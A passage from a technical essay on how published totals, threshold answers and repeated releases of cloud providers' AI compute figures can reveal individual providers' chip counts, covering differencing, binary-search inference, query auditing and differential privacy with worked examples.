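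Errors of this size do occur. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction to the "Other" category, which had wrongly included Oracle's Nvidia chips. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the estimated world total. Another entry describes a bug that made the Nvidia model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, and so count too few chips.

Estimates also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, also by You, reports that TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025.

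Observers can no longer assume that Google owns all of its TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of them in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that it could receive 10% to 20% of the year's production. An observer who used the end-of-2025 figures to interpret a total for late 2026 would need much wider margins than those in the example. This uncertainty gives the providers some protection as long as they keep growing and analysts have not updated their estimates.

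### Whether good public estimates make the total harmless

A total can add little harm if analysts already have a good estimate of the target provider in particular. For example, if B already knew A to within ±0.1, and C and D to within ±0.3 each, the total would reveal only 0.04 bits about A.

A total reveals more about one provider when the public has good estimates of the others, as the case with C and D at ±0.1 showed. Whether the reply works therefore depends on whose figures the public knows well. Epoch AI's error margins are narrow for CoreWeave, which publishes a lot about its chips, and wider for Google, which owns the most chips. In a total that included both, CoreWeave's figure would do very little to hide Google's.

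The reply is also right to separate what B knew beforehand from what the total added. After the release, B has an 85% chance of estimating A to within half a million, but it already had a 60% chance, so the release added 25 percentage points. If B knew C and D to within ± 0.1, its chance would rise from the same 60% to more than 99%, and the release would add about 40 points. Some statistical agencies apply a rule of this kind, comparing an observer's best estimate before publication with the best estimate afterwards.

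The leakage stays at 0.79 bits if all of B's errors grow or shrink by the same factor, so the figure in bits can be misleading on its own. If the errors were a tenth as large, B's error on A would fall from 0.06 to 0.035 million, too small an improvement to matter much in a bid for a large customer. If they were twice as large, B would still be uncertain by about 0.7 million after learning the total. B's errors might be closer to this second case if a regulator totalled compute used instead of chips owned, since outsiders find usage harder to estimate. The regulator would need to consider both how much B's error falls and how much remains.

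The total can also reveal more after the regulator has published it and can no longer take it back. CoreWeave's filing of March 2025 gave its chip counts for the ends of 2022, 2023 and 2024, so anyone with an industry total for one of those dates could then have subtracted CoreWeave's count. If C published its exact figure a year after the total in the example, B's error on A would fall from 0.35 to 0.27 and the leakage would rise from 0.79 to 1.16 bits, even though A had disclosed nothing new.

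## What a yes-or-no answer about a threshold gives away

The four invented providers could replace their published total of 13.0 million with a threshold bit, such as whether the total is above 12 million.

### How much one answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average, and it carries that much only if the observer thought both answers equally likely. If the observer gives "yes" a probability *p*, the average information in the answer is its binary entropy:

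*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A yes-or-no answer reveals 1 bit of information on average when the observer thinks both answers are equally likely, and the average falls towards 0 as either answer becomes certain. An observer who gave the less likely answer a 5% chance would learn about 0.29 bits on average.

B has 3.5 million H100-equivalents, so it can infer from "above 12 million" that A, C and D together have more than 8.5 million. B had already estimated their combined figure at 9.2 ± 0.73 million from public data, which made a "yes" about 83% likely. The answer therefore carries 0.66 bits about that combined figure. It leaks an average of 0.28 bits about A, compared with 0.79 bits for the full total. After a "yes", B's estimate of A moves from 4.6 ± 0.6 million to about 4.75 ± 0.52 million. The chance that this estimate is within half a million of A's true figure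 rises from 60% to 67%, whereas learning the full total would have raised it to 85%.

For any threshold, a single truthful yes-or-no answer reveals no more about A, on average, than the total does, because anyone who knows the total can work out the answer. In information theory, this is called the data-processing inequality.

The average is a poor guide to how much an unlikely answer reveals. If B had heard "no", it would have cut its estimate of A to about 3.9 ± 0.4. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, distinguish static leakage, which covers every answer a system might give, from dynamic leakage, which concerns the answer it actually gave. *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) measures a single answer by its self-information, −log₂ of the probability the observer gave it. By this measure, "yes"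 carries 0.27 bits and "no" carries 2.6. An answer with a 5% chance carries 4.3 bits, even though the average for that question is only 0.29.

Comparing the observer's entropy before and after a single answer is a poor way to measure what that answer reveals. Soares and colleagues discuss an example in which an observer gives one secret value a 7/8 chance and two others 1/16 each, then learns that the favoured value is wrong. The observer's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, even though the observer has learned something important.

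If a regulator withheld only the surprising answer because it revealed too much, its silence would reveal that answer anyway. *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* warns more generally that a controller may open a new leak if it changes its behaviour according to the secret.

### Several thresholds for the same data

One answer leaves B with a wide range of possible values for its rivals' combined figure, but further questions about the same figures can narrow it quickly. Suppose B knows only that A, C and D have between 7 and 13 million together. B can subtract its own 3.5 million from any threshold on the total to get a threshold on their combined figure. The best question halves the range, and each one after it can halve it again.

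| Is the total above … (million) | Which asks whether A + C + D is above … | Answer | Range left for A + C + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 10.0 | no | 7.0 to 10.0 |
| 12.0 | 8.5 | yes | 8.5 to 10.0 |
| 12.75 | 9.25 | yes | 9.25 to 10.0 |
| 13.125 | 9.625 | no | 9.25 to 9.625 |
| 12.9375 | 9.4375 | yes | 9.4375 to 9.625 |

With binary search, five answers shrink a range of 6 million to 6 million/2⁵, or about 0.19 million. Five more would bring the range below 0.006 million but would hardly improve B's estimate of A. Combined with B's estimates from public data, the first five already place A at about 4.8 ± 0.35 million, the same estimate the exact total would give. The remaining error comes from B's uncertainty about C and D, which no question about the total can remove.

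The search works this well because each threshold depends on the previous answer. If the regulator had fixed five evenly spaced thresholds in advance, it would have learned only which of six ranges, each 1 million wide, contained the sum.

### McFIL and the two millionaires

*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) presents a tool that finds such sequences of questions automatically. The user describes the function that a secure protocol will compute as a logical circuit. The tool looks for the attacker's input that would split the remaining candidates for the secret most evenly, runs the function with that input, discards every candidate that doesn't fit the result, and repeats. It uses only the answers that the protocol is supposed to release, without attacking the cryptography.

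Their simplest case is the millionaires' problem, a standard cryptography puzzle in which two people want to learn who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Suppose the honest player's wealth is a 32-bit number, a whole number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. The attacker falsely enters the midpoint of that range as its own wealth, and the answer reveals which half contains the honest player's number. By repeating this with the midpoint of the remaining range, the attacker learns the exact number after 32 runs, although every run was secure by the cryptographer's definition.

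The figure of 32 comes from working through the example by hand. In automated trials on 64-bit numbers, the tool needed between 69 and 97 runs. Perfect halving would take 64, but the tool only approximates the best split.

Zinkus and colleagues also tested a function modelled on the Boston pay survey. It averages two salaries and tells the attacker only whether the attacker's salary is below the average. With two salaries, that shows which is higher, so the attacker can again use binary search. The tool needed about 22 runs on average to recover the more significant half of the other salary's binary digits, enough to place the salary in a range.

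### A false input under a fixed threshold

A law that fixed the threshold at 12 million would seem to rule out this kind of search. But in the millionaires' problem nobody changes the rule either. The attacker changes its own input, and B could do the same. If B reports a figure *y*, the answer is "yes" exactly when

A + C + D > 12 − *y*.

B could ask all five questions in the table by reporting 2.0, 3.5, 2.75, 2.375 and 2.5625 million in turn, without anyone changing the legal threshold. Baccarini and colleagues proved that a contributor to a sum learns no more by lying, but that result doesn't apply to a yes-or-no answer about a threshold. Even in a single run, B could make both answers equally likely by reporting 2.8 million instead of 3.5 million, which would raise the average leakage about A from 0.28 to 0.41 bits.

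In practice, the search faces obstacles that the tool's trials leave out. B needs its rivals to rerun the computation on unchanged figures, which won't happen if a provider enters new data once a quarter. B's false reports would also corrupt the official result. If B reported 2.0 million, the total would appear to be 11.5 million and the regulator would wrongly get a "no", and an audit of B's chips could expose the lie. Even if the search succeeded, B would learn only that A, C and D have 9.5 million together.

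*McFIL* shows that a security proof for one run doesn't limit what several runs reveal, though it doesn't show that a single honest answer about four providers would expose any of them.

Attackers can exploit a yes-or-no answer in real products when they can change the input. In *Swipe Left for Identity Theft*, Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues examined fifteen dating apps in January 2023 and found that four (Badoo, Bumble, Hinge and Hily) revealed users' locations this way. Each app lets a user filter profiles by distance. An attacker can fake their position and move it step by step until the victim drops out of the results, at which point the victim is exactly the filter's distance away. Three such points reveal the victim's location. Hinge and Hily were vulnerable even though neither shows distances on screen.

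Tinder and LOVOO prevented the attack by moving every user to a fixed point in a grid square, a mile wide on Tinder and a kilometre on LOVOO, before calculating distances. Cloud providers could likewise round their figures to the nearest half million before entering them. B could then find only the rounded sum of its rivals' figures, which might be up to 0.75 million from the true sum. This would protect A only slightly. After a complete search, B's error in estimating A's figure would be about 0.38 million instead of 0.35 million, because B's uncertainty about C and D already exceeds the rounding error. The regulator would also occasionally get a wrong answer, since four rounding errors could shift the total by up to a million.

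### The quarter in which the answer changes

Honest reporting under a fixed threshold can still reveal more over time, because the figures grow. Suppose the providers answer the 12 million question every quarter, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes" in the quarter when the total rises from 11.3 to 13.0 million. Over the same three months B has grown from 3.0 to 3.5 million. B can now draw two conclusions:

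- last quarter, A, C and D had at most 12 − 3.0 = 9.0 million together;
- this quarter, they have more than 12 − 3.5 = 8.5 million.

If B is also confident that its rivals can't have grown by more than 15% in three months, it can conclude that they have at most 9.0 × 1.15, or 10.35 million. B then knows the range is 8.5 to 10.35 million, assuming it is right about growth. The latest "yes" alone would have given it only the lower limit.

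More frequent answers narrow the range. With steady growth and a monthly answer, the total would pass 12 million in the second month of the quarter, and the same reasoning would place A, C and D within a range of about 0.6 million instead of 1.85 million. With a yearly answer, growth of 15% a quarter compounds to 75% a year, so the crossing would show only that the total was between 12 and 21 million.

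In a long run of answers, however, each carries less than a bit on average. If the total never falls, eight quarterly answers can form only nine sequences, since the first "yes" comes in one of the eight quarters or not at all. The sequence therefore carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and nearly all of what B learns about the total's size comes from when the answer changes. Once the answer is "yes" and everyone expects further growth, later answers reveal almost nothing.

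### A bound on the total as a bound on one provider

A single answer can be revealing if B already knows most of the other figures. Suppose B knows C and D to within ±0.1 million each, as in the earlier case of well-known spectators, and puts them at 4.6 million together. "Above 12 million" then means A has more than about 3.9 million, but B already thought that likely, so it learns little from this answer.

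A threshold of 12.75 million would be much worse for A. The dividing line would fall at 4.65 million, near the middle of the range B considers possible for A, and the answer would leak 0.76 bits on average. That is nearly as much as the exact total leaked when B knew C and D only to ± 0.3. In the example, the answer would be "yes", and B's estimate of A would change from 4.6 ± 0.6 to about 5.1 ± 0.37.

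A threshold on one developer's use of compute could have the same effect without any market estimates. If only two providers serve the developer, each can subtract its own supply from the threshold and learn from the answer whether the other's supply exceeds the difference, as in the millionaires' problem.

### Who sets the threshold, and who hears the answer

Arms-control inspectors have long worked with threshold answers. They can check a nuclear weapon component without learning its design by using an instrument that measures the item behind a barrier and displays only whether it meets an agreed threshold. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes an arrangement in which the owner and the inspector agree in advance on what the instrument will test, and either can veto its design. Cloud providers could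 ask for the same right. If they run the secure computation themselves, they could build the agreed threshold into the software, so that the regulator couldn't ask about 12.75 million after getting the answer for 12 million.

The threshold can be sensitive too. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, reports that Russia treated its definition of weapons-grade plutonium as secret, so the designers of a joint demonstration couldn't use it. They instead chose a ratio of 0.1 between two plutonium isotopes, which is far from both the ratio in American weapons-grade plutonium and the ratio of about 0.25 in reactor-grade plutonium. Similarly, a regulator that already held private records on the providers might hint at their total compute by choosing a threshold close to it.

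The plutonium test could settle the question and reveal little because the two kinds of material are far enough apart to fit a threshold between them. An industry's computing capacity has no such gap, since it passes through every value as it grows. The regulator learns most from a threshold near the true total, but so does B. A threshold that everyone expects the industry to be well above or below would protect the providers, but the regulator would learn little from the answer.

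A threshold in a fast-growing industry will also go out of date. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its training threshold of 10²⁵ operations when technical progress makes that necessary (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The American order of 2023 allowed the Commerce Department to modify its thresholds, and the department's draft rule raised the network speed at which a cluster would count from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). These thresholds apply to single models or clusters. If a regulator revised a threshold on the industry's total in the same way, the providers would have to answer a new question after each revision, and each later crossing would show when their total reached another known level. Publishing a schedule of thresholds in advance would at least prevent the regulator from choosing the next one based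 on the last answer.

A protocol's security proof may not cover what repeated answers reveal. *BlindStep* (2026) presents a protocol for reasoning jointly over private data and gives a security theorem for a single run. The paper warns that repeated answers about related inputs may reveal coarse information about the underlying data, and it leaves control of parameters that depend on earlier answers to whoever deploys the protocol. A regulator would therefore need its own limit on how many answers it may collect, and it could also add noise to the threshold test.

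If the protocol delivers the answer only to the regulator, rivals learn nothing directly, and B gets no feedback to guide a search with false inputs. But the answer would be hard to keep secret if it triggered a public duty. For example, the law might impose new security requirements on every large provider once the total passed 12 million. B would then learn the answer when the requirements took effect, and could work out from the date which quarter the total passed 12 million.

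## How repeated totals can be subtracted to isolate one provider

Suppose the regulator publishes two exact totals for the same date. The total for all four providers is 13.0 million H100-equivalents, and the total for A, B and C is 11.0 million. Anyone can subtract 11.0 from 13.0 and learn that D has 2.0 million. Each total covers at least three companies, so both satisfy a three-participant minimum.

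Statisticians call this differencing. Unlike B's estimate of A from a single total, it is exact and needs no outside data. An outsider who contributes nothing can do it just as well. Baccarini and colleagues encountered a case of it in their repeated salary surveys, when only the target dropped out.

### Which totals expose a provider

An observer can add, subtract and scale any number of totals, so checking them in pairs is not enough. A general test from linear algebra represents each total as a row of four numbers, in the order A, B, C, D, with a 1 for each provider included and a 0 for each one left out. The full total is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the total for A, B and C is (1, 1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which represents D alone. A row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere is called a unit vector.

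The span of a set of rows is everything an observer can make by scaling the rows and adding them together. The totals determine a provider's exact figure if and only if that provider's unit vector lies in the span. An observer that is also a contributor already knows its own figure, so it adds its own unit vector to the set, and companies that pool their figures add one row each. *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) traces the test to Audit Expert, a scheme from the early 1980s that kept the rows for every question a database had answered and checked each new question against them.

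A simpler check by hand is to look for a change in the providers' figures that leaves every published total the same. If such a change can alter A's figure, the totals do not determine A. Suppose the regulator publishes only A + B + C = 11.0 and A + B + D = 10.5. Both totals stay the same if 1.0 is added to A and taken from B, or if 1.0 is added to A and 1.0 is taken from each of C and D. An outsider therefore cannot work out any provider's figure, but can learn that C has exactly 0.5 million more than D. Ahlswede and Aydinian, in *On Security of Statistical Databases*, mention a stricter standard of security under which revealing a difference like this also counts as a breach.

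If the regulator publishes all four of the possible three-provider totals, it reveals everyone.

| Provider left out | Total for the other three | 13.0 minus that total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | A = 5.0 |
| B | 9.5 | B = 3.5 |
| C | 10.5 | C = 2.5 |
| D | 11.0 | D = 2.0 |

Readers can work out the 13.0 even if the regulator doesn't publish it. The four totals add up to 39.0, and each provider is in three of them, so the full total must be 39.0/3. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) solves the general form of this case and states that nobody can isolate one provider's figure with fewer than four such totals unless they know one of the figures in advance.

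B already knows its own figure, 3.5, and can subtract it from the three totals that include B to get A + C = 7.5, A + D = 7.0 and C + D = 4.5. Adding 7.5 to 7.0 and subtracting 4.5 gives 10.0, which is twice A's figure, so A is 5.0, C is 2.5 and D is 2.0. B therefore needs only three totals to work out every provider's figure, rather than the four an outsider needs.

B can learn one rival's figure from two totals if one of them leaves B out. It can subtract A + C = 7.5 from A + C + D = 9.5 to get D = 2.0. If both totals include B, as with 11.0 and 10.5, B learns no rival's exact figure. But C learns D's, because C knows its own figure is 2.5 and can see from the totals that D's is 0.5 lower. Dobkin and colleagues describe the same method with averages. A user who knows one person's value asks for the averages of two groups that are identical except that one contains this person and the other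 contains the target.

With four contributors, any two exact totals for the same date that cover different groups let at least one contributor work out a rival's exact figure. If one total covers all four companies and the other covers three, anyone can subtract to find the figure of the company left out. If both cover three, each total includes one company that the other omits, and those two companies can work out each other's figures. If a total covers only two companies, each can work out the other's figure without a second total.

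Individual figures are easier to hide from outsiders than from the providers themselves. Ahlswede and Aydinian report a theorem of Miller and colleagues on the largest number of sums that can be released without determining any single figure. For four figures the maximum is six, including the empty sum. The other five could be A + C, A + D, B + C, B + D and the full total. An outsider could not work out any single figure from these, because adding 1.0 to both A and B and subtracting 1.0 from both C and D would leave all five sums unchanged. But a provider could subtract its own figure from a two-company total to find the other company's figure.

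### Breakdowns by region, chip or customer

A regulator would be unlikely to publish a total for everyone except D on purpose, but it might well publish breakdowns by region, chip type or class of customer, and some providers will be absent from some categories. Suppose D is the only provider with data centres in the north-west. The regulator withholds the north-western figure because it has a single contributor, but publishes the national total of 13.0 million and the figures for the other regions, which add up to 12.4 million. Anyone can then subtract the second number from the first to find that D's north-western capacity is 0.6 million.

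*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) explains that census agencies deal with this by withholding more cells until the subtraction no longer works. In the main US statistics on employment and wages by industry, agencies withhold about 60% of 3.6 million figures, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025). Even then, the withholding protects only against people who use linear algebra and have no outside data.

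Withholding every category with fewer than three contributors would not solve the problem either. Dobkin and colleagues give an example in which nine political donors are grouped by industry, party, region and how much favour the administration showed them. Each of the twelve categories contains exactly three donors, and the database releases only the category totals, but those totals are enough to calculate all nine donations.

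Overlapping categories carry the same risk. *Privacy risk in GeoData* (2024) gives the example of one table for people aged 20 to 25 and another for people aged 20 to 24. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the 25-year-olds. If a regulator raised its reporting threshold for clusters, it might publish the industry's total under both the old and new thresholds so that readers could compare them. The difference would be the capacity of the clusters between the two thresholds, which might all belong to one company.

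Inconsistent record-keeping makes such subtractions less reliable. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022) combined Brazilian trade tables by city, by state and by individual transaction to recover details that the government had tried to hide. The tables followed different rules about which transactions to include, and the government had removed all transaction details for 2,277 of 7,062 product codes in one month's imports. Both problems hampered the attack but did not prevent it, and only the removal was meant to protect confidentiality. Cloud providers might get similar accidental protection if the regional and national totals used different definitions of a working chip.

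### Late filers, corrections and dropouts

Differencing also works when the regulator publishes the same total twice. If D files late, anyone who knows D was missing can subtract the preliminary total of 11.0 from the final total of 13.0 to get D's figure, 2.0. Shieh and Lin describe the same problem in databases that change, where asking for an average before and after someone joins reveals the newcomer's value. Totals published before and after a provider joins the scheme, leaves it or sells its cloud business can be subtracted in the same way.

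Keeping the missing company's name secret would not help much. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) uses the sums from many rounds, along with records of how often each user participated, to reconstruct who took part in each round. With four providers, an observer only needs to compare the gap of 2.0 million with public estimates of each provider's size, which point to D.

Corrections usually reveal less. Suppose C counts 0.4 million chips twice, and the regulator lowers its published total from 13.4 million to 13.0 million. Anyone who knows that C made the mistake learns how large it was, but not how much compute C has. A change of definition reveals a sum across providers instead of one provider's figure. If the regulator reissued the total to exclude chips awaiting installation, and it fell from 13.0 million to 10.4 million, the difference of 2.6 million would cover all four providers' uninstalled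 chips. B could subtract its own 0.7 million, leaving 1.9 million for its three rivals. That would be informative mainly if B knew that only one of them had many uninstalled chips.

Secure aggregation can produce the extra total, because cryptographers often design it to keep working when a participant fails to respond. In a common design, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. Each resulting figure looks random, but the random numbers cancel when a server adds the figures up. *Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation* (2024) works through a case with four users in which the second sends nothing. Three random numbers then fail to cancel, so the server removes them with the remaining users' help and recovers the sum of those users' figures. If B dropped out, the server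 would get 9.5. If B came back the next day and the providers repeated the computation, the server would get 13.0 and could work out that B has 3.5.

The cryptography works as designed here. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) presents a protocol that computes the correct sum for the remaining users as long as more than half of all users finish, which would mean at least three of four. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2026) uses no server, and every remaining participant learns the sum. Its security definition, like the theorem for *BlindStep*, covers a single run, so it does not extend to a rerun with everyone present.

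According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in collaborative machine learning, a dishonest server could also receive D's disguised figure, falsely tell the other participants that D had dropped out, and use their help to remove the disguise. The standard remedy is to give each participant a second random number. This stops the server from reading D's figure directly, but it doesn't stop anyone from subtracting one released total from another.

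Designers built dropout handling for systems with thousands of phones that lose their connections. A regulator with four corporate contributors could wait to release anything until all four had responded.

### When the figures change between releases

All the exact results so far assume that no provider's figure changes between totals. If the figures do change, each provider has a separate unknown for each date, and the observer has too few equations to solve for any of them exactly. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and a server adds up their updates. It shows that a server which sees the sum for users 1, 2 and 3 and then the sum for users 1 and 2 can approximate user 3's update if the updates have barely changed. The paper treats unchanging updates as the worst case for privacy,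 since any change adds unknowns.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the other providers' figures have changed between the two totals. Suppose every provider grows by 15% a quarter. The regulator publishes the total of 11.0 for A, B and C, and later publishes one for all four. An observer who subtracts 11.0 from the later total will count the growth of A, B and C as part of D's compute. An observer who knows only that growth is between 10% and 20% a quarter, and adjusts for it, will get a closer estimate.

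| Time between the two totals | Error in D's figure if the observer ignores growth (million) | Largest error if the observer allows for 15% growth (million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One week | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| One month | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| One quarter | 1.65 | 0.55 |

A rerun within a week is therefore almost as revealing as one on the same day. After a quarter, subtraction is about as imprecise as B's estimate of D from public data, which had a standard deviation of 0.3 million. Growth gives the largest provider less protection. If A were missing from the earlier total, the other three would have only 8.0 million between them, so the errors would be smaller, both in absolute terms and relative to A's 5.0 million.

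The regulator can expose a provider by publishing successive totals, even if all four contribute every time. In the quarter used earlier, the total rose from 11.3 to 13.0 million and B's own fleet grew from 3.0 to 3.5 million. Suppose A also opened a large new cluster that quarter without saying how large. By subtracting its own growth, B can tell that the other three grew by 1.2 million combined. If B expects C and D to have added 0.15 million each, give or take 0.1 million, it can estimate A's growth at 0.9 ± 0.14 million, compared with a true figure of 1.0 million in this example.

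B can estimate A's growth more precisely than the size of A's whole fleet, where its error was ± 0.35, because it needs to know only how much C and D have changed, not how large they are. If B has always put C's fleet 0.3 million too low, the error is the same in both quarters and cancels. The growth figure may also be more useful to B, since new capacity is what A has available to sell. An outsider would do worse, overestimating the new cluster by 0.7 million if it attributed the whole 1.7 million increase to A.

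This kind of estimation has worked on published data. *Privacy Assessment of De-identified Opal Data* (2017) examined records of public transport journeys in New South Wales, which the state had released in several tables. One table gave counts by time and place, with small counts removed, and another gave counts by time alone. The paper showed that a removed count could sometimes be estimated from the corresponding total, but only as a range of likely values, because the state had also altered the counts slightly.

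The span test does not detect such estimates. Denning and Schlorer note that Audit Expert detects only the disclosure of exact values, and that checking for approximate ones would take considerably more computation. A regulator who ran the test on two successive full totals would find no unit vector in the span and might wrongly conclude that A's new cluster was safe.

### Results that depend on having many records

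Computer scientists worked out much of this theory in the 1970s for databases that answer statistical questions about people. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small groups usually fails to protect such a database, although many designers had believed it was enough. A user can usually get the answer anyway by adding extra people to a small group and then subtracting them from the result.

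Their example is a college with twelve staff and students, whose database refuses any question about fewer than two or more than ten of them. Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The women's salaries add up to $90,000, and those of all the women who are not computer science professors add up to $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. The description of the second group is what Denning and colleagues call a tracker. This individual tracker, which Jan Schlörer had discovered earlier, works only for Dodd. Their own contribution was the general tracker, a single group that a user can combine with any target to answer any forbidden question. If *T* is the tracker group and *q* is the sum over a group, then

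*q*(target) = *q*(target or *T*) + *q*(target or not *T*) − *q*(everyone).

Together, the two middle terms count the target twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the sum for everyone leaves the target's salary. With men as the tracker group, Dodd's salary is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, which is again $15,000.

A general tracker can exist only if the database has at least four times as many records as the smallest group it will answer questions about. If that minimum is three, a general tracker needs at least twelve records, while a pair of trackers used together can work with nine. Neither method applies to four providers, but an observer wouldn't need them because simple subtraction is enough. The paper's argument that a database must refuse questions about very large groups as well as very small ones still applies, since subtracting the total for everyone except one person from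 the full total reveals that person's value. With four providers and a minimum of three, a regulator that also withheld any total leaving out only one or two providers could publish only the full total.

Dobkin and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how many sums an attacker needs to isolate one value. If each sum covers *k* records, no two sums share more than *r* records, and the attacker already knows *l* values, the attack takes at least 1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r* sums. In a large database, keeping *r* small can make the attack long or even impossible. Among four providers, any two groups of three share two members, so the lower limit is only two sums, whether or not the attacker already knows one value.

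In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim extended the theory to inexact answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains Dinur and Nissim's two theorems. Each of *n* people has a secret yes-or-no attribute, and the attacker asks how many people in various groups have it. Each answer may be wrong by up to *e* people.

In the first theorem, the attacker asks about all 2ⁿ possible groups and then picks any list of secrets that fits every answer to within *e*. The people whom the list wrongly marks "no" are one of these groups. The true count for that group is its size, and the count according to the list is zero. Both are within *e* of the answer, so the group has at most 2*e* people. The same holds for those wrongly marked "yes", so the list is wrong about at most 4*e* people. If every answer is within 5% of *n*, the attacker gets at least 80% of the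 secrets right.

The second theorem needs far fewer questions, a number proportional to *n*, each about a randomly chosen group. The attacker then makes at most a constant times *e*² wrong guesses, so the attack works only if *e* is well below the square root of *n*. Among a million people, an attacker could still recover nearly everyone's secret from answers that were off by a few dozen.

The second theorem is of no practical use for four providers, because the square root of four is two and the theorem does not specify the constant. The first applies to any number of records, and Cohen and colleagues note that it also covers secrets that are ordinary numbers, such as compute figures. But with four providers, its sixteen questions include one about each provider alone, so an attacker who could ask them would not need the theorem. So and colleagues also prove that a server that picks participants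 at random can almost certainly reconstruct every user's update after as many rounds as there are users, but the probability approaches certainty only as the number of users grows.

How well rounding the totals protects the providers depends on how coarse the rounding is. If the regulator rounds each total to the nearest 0.1 million, each is wrong by at most 0.05 million, and subtracting the three-provider total from the full one still gives D's figure to within 0.1 million. If it rounds to the nearest million, the subtraction gives 2 million with a possible error of 1 million either way, and B already knew more than that about D from public data.

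## Adding noise and limiting the number of queries

Exact subtraction requires at least two error-free totals. A regulator can protect the providers by withholding the second total, or by adding random errors to the totals so that subtracting one from another gives a poor estimate. Both methods require a query budget, which limits how many questions the regulator answers or how much the answers can reveal in combination.

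### Counting and vetting questions

The simplest query budget is a fixed schedule, such as one total for all four providers at the end of each quarter. This excludes regional breakdowns, preliminary figures and queries prompted by earlier answers. Designers of large databases have also limited how many records two queries may share. With four providers, a limit of one shared provider would allow only one three-provider total, because any two such totals share at least two providers.

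Limiting the number of queries is a crude protection, because an attacker learns something from every answer. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on checking synthetic data against real records, simulates an attacker who asks about random combinations drawn from 400 records. The attacker recovered an average of 64% of the records with 40 answers and 84% with 200. With 360 answers, the attacker recovered every record in half of the trials, and with 400, in all of them. When only four providers contribute, three or four totals are enough to recover each provider's figure.

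An auditor can instead check each question against past answers, as Audit Expert did, and refuse it if the new answer combined with the earlier ones would expose someone. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline auditing, which finds a breach after the answers are out, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each question before any answer is released. A regulator can't recall a published total, so it needs online auditing.

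With four providers, an online auditor can approve only one exact total per date, because two exact totals that cover different groups on the same date always expose some provider's figure. The full total is the best choice. After subtracting its own figure, each provider is left with the sum of three unknown figures, instead of the two that a three-provider total would leave.

### What a refusal reveals

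Refusing to answer a question can reveal a provider's figure. Suppose the regulator also answers questions about the largest fleet in a group, and has said that the largest of all four is 5.0 million H100-equivalents. An outsider then asks for the largest among B, C and D. The true answer is 3.5 million, which would show that A has 5.0 million, so the regulator refuses. But if B, C or D had also had 5.0 million, the regulator would have answered, because the answer would not have exposed A. The outsider can therefore conclude from the refusal that A has 5.0 million.

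Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way round this. The auditor decides whether to answer from the earlier questions and answers and the wording of the new question, without looking at the data behind the new answer. The person asking could make the same decision, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. In the example, any answer below 5.0 million would expose A, so the auditor would refuse whatever the true figures were. It therefore also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another way to avoid the problem for sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

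For sums alone, the span test already meets this standard, because it depends only on which providers each total includes. But refusals can again reveal information if the auditor also tries to prevent close estimates. If it refuses whenever the true total would let someone estimate a provider's figure to within 10%, it has to look at the figures, and a refusal would suggest that one provider is unusually large.

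### Differential privacy

As Sandhu and colleagues point out, reducing what a sum reveals requires a different output, for example a sum with noise. Differential privacy is a way of deciding how much noise to add. Call two sets of data neighbours if they differ only in one contributor's data. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any neighbours *X* and *X*′ and any set of answers *R*,

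Pr[*M*(*X*) is in *R*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*X*′) is in *R*].

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1, no answer can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one set of data as under a neighbouring set. Ravi (2026) explains in *Your bids are showing* that the definition of neighbours determines what the guarantee protects. A regulator could define neighbours as data sets that differ by one provider's whole fleet, or only by a limited change in that fleet.

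The Laplace mechanism adds noise *z* with a probability density proportional to exp(−|*z*|/*b*), where

*b* = largest possible change in the total / ε.

If one provider's figure changes, the true total changes by the same amount. The probability density of any given answer then changes by a factor of at most exp(largest possible change/*b*), which is exp(ε). The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × *b*.

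Suppose each provider may contribute up to 6 million and the regulator wants to hide whether a provider is in the total. With ε = 1, *b* is 6 million and the standard deviation is about 8.5 million, compared with a total of 13.0 million. The noisy total would be negative about 6% of the time. At 15% growth a quarter, A would also pass the 6 million limit within two quarters. The regulator would then have to cut off part of A's figure or add more noise.

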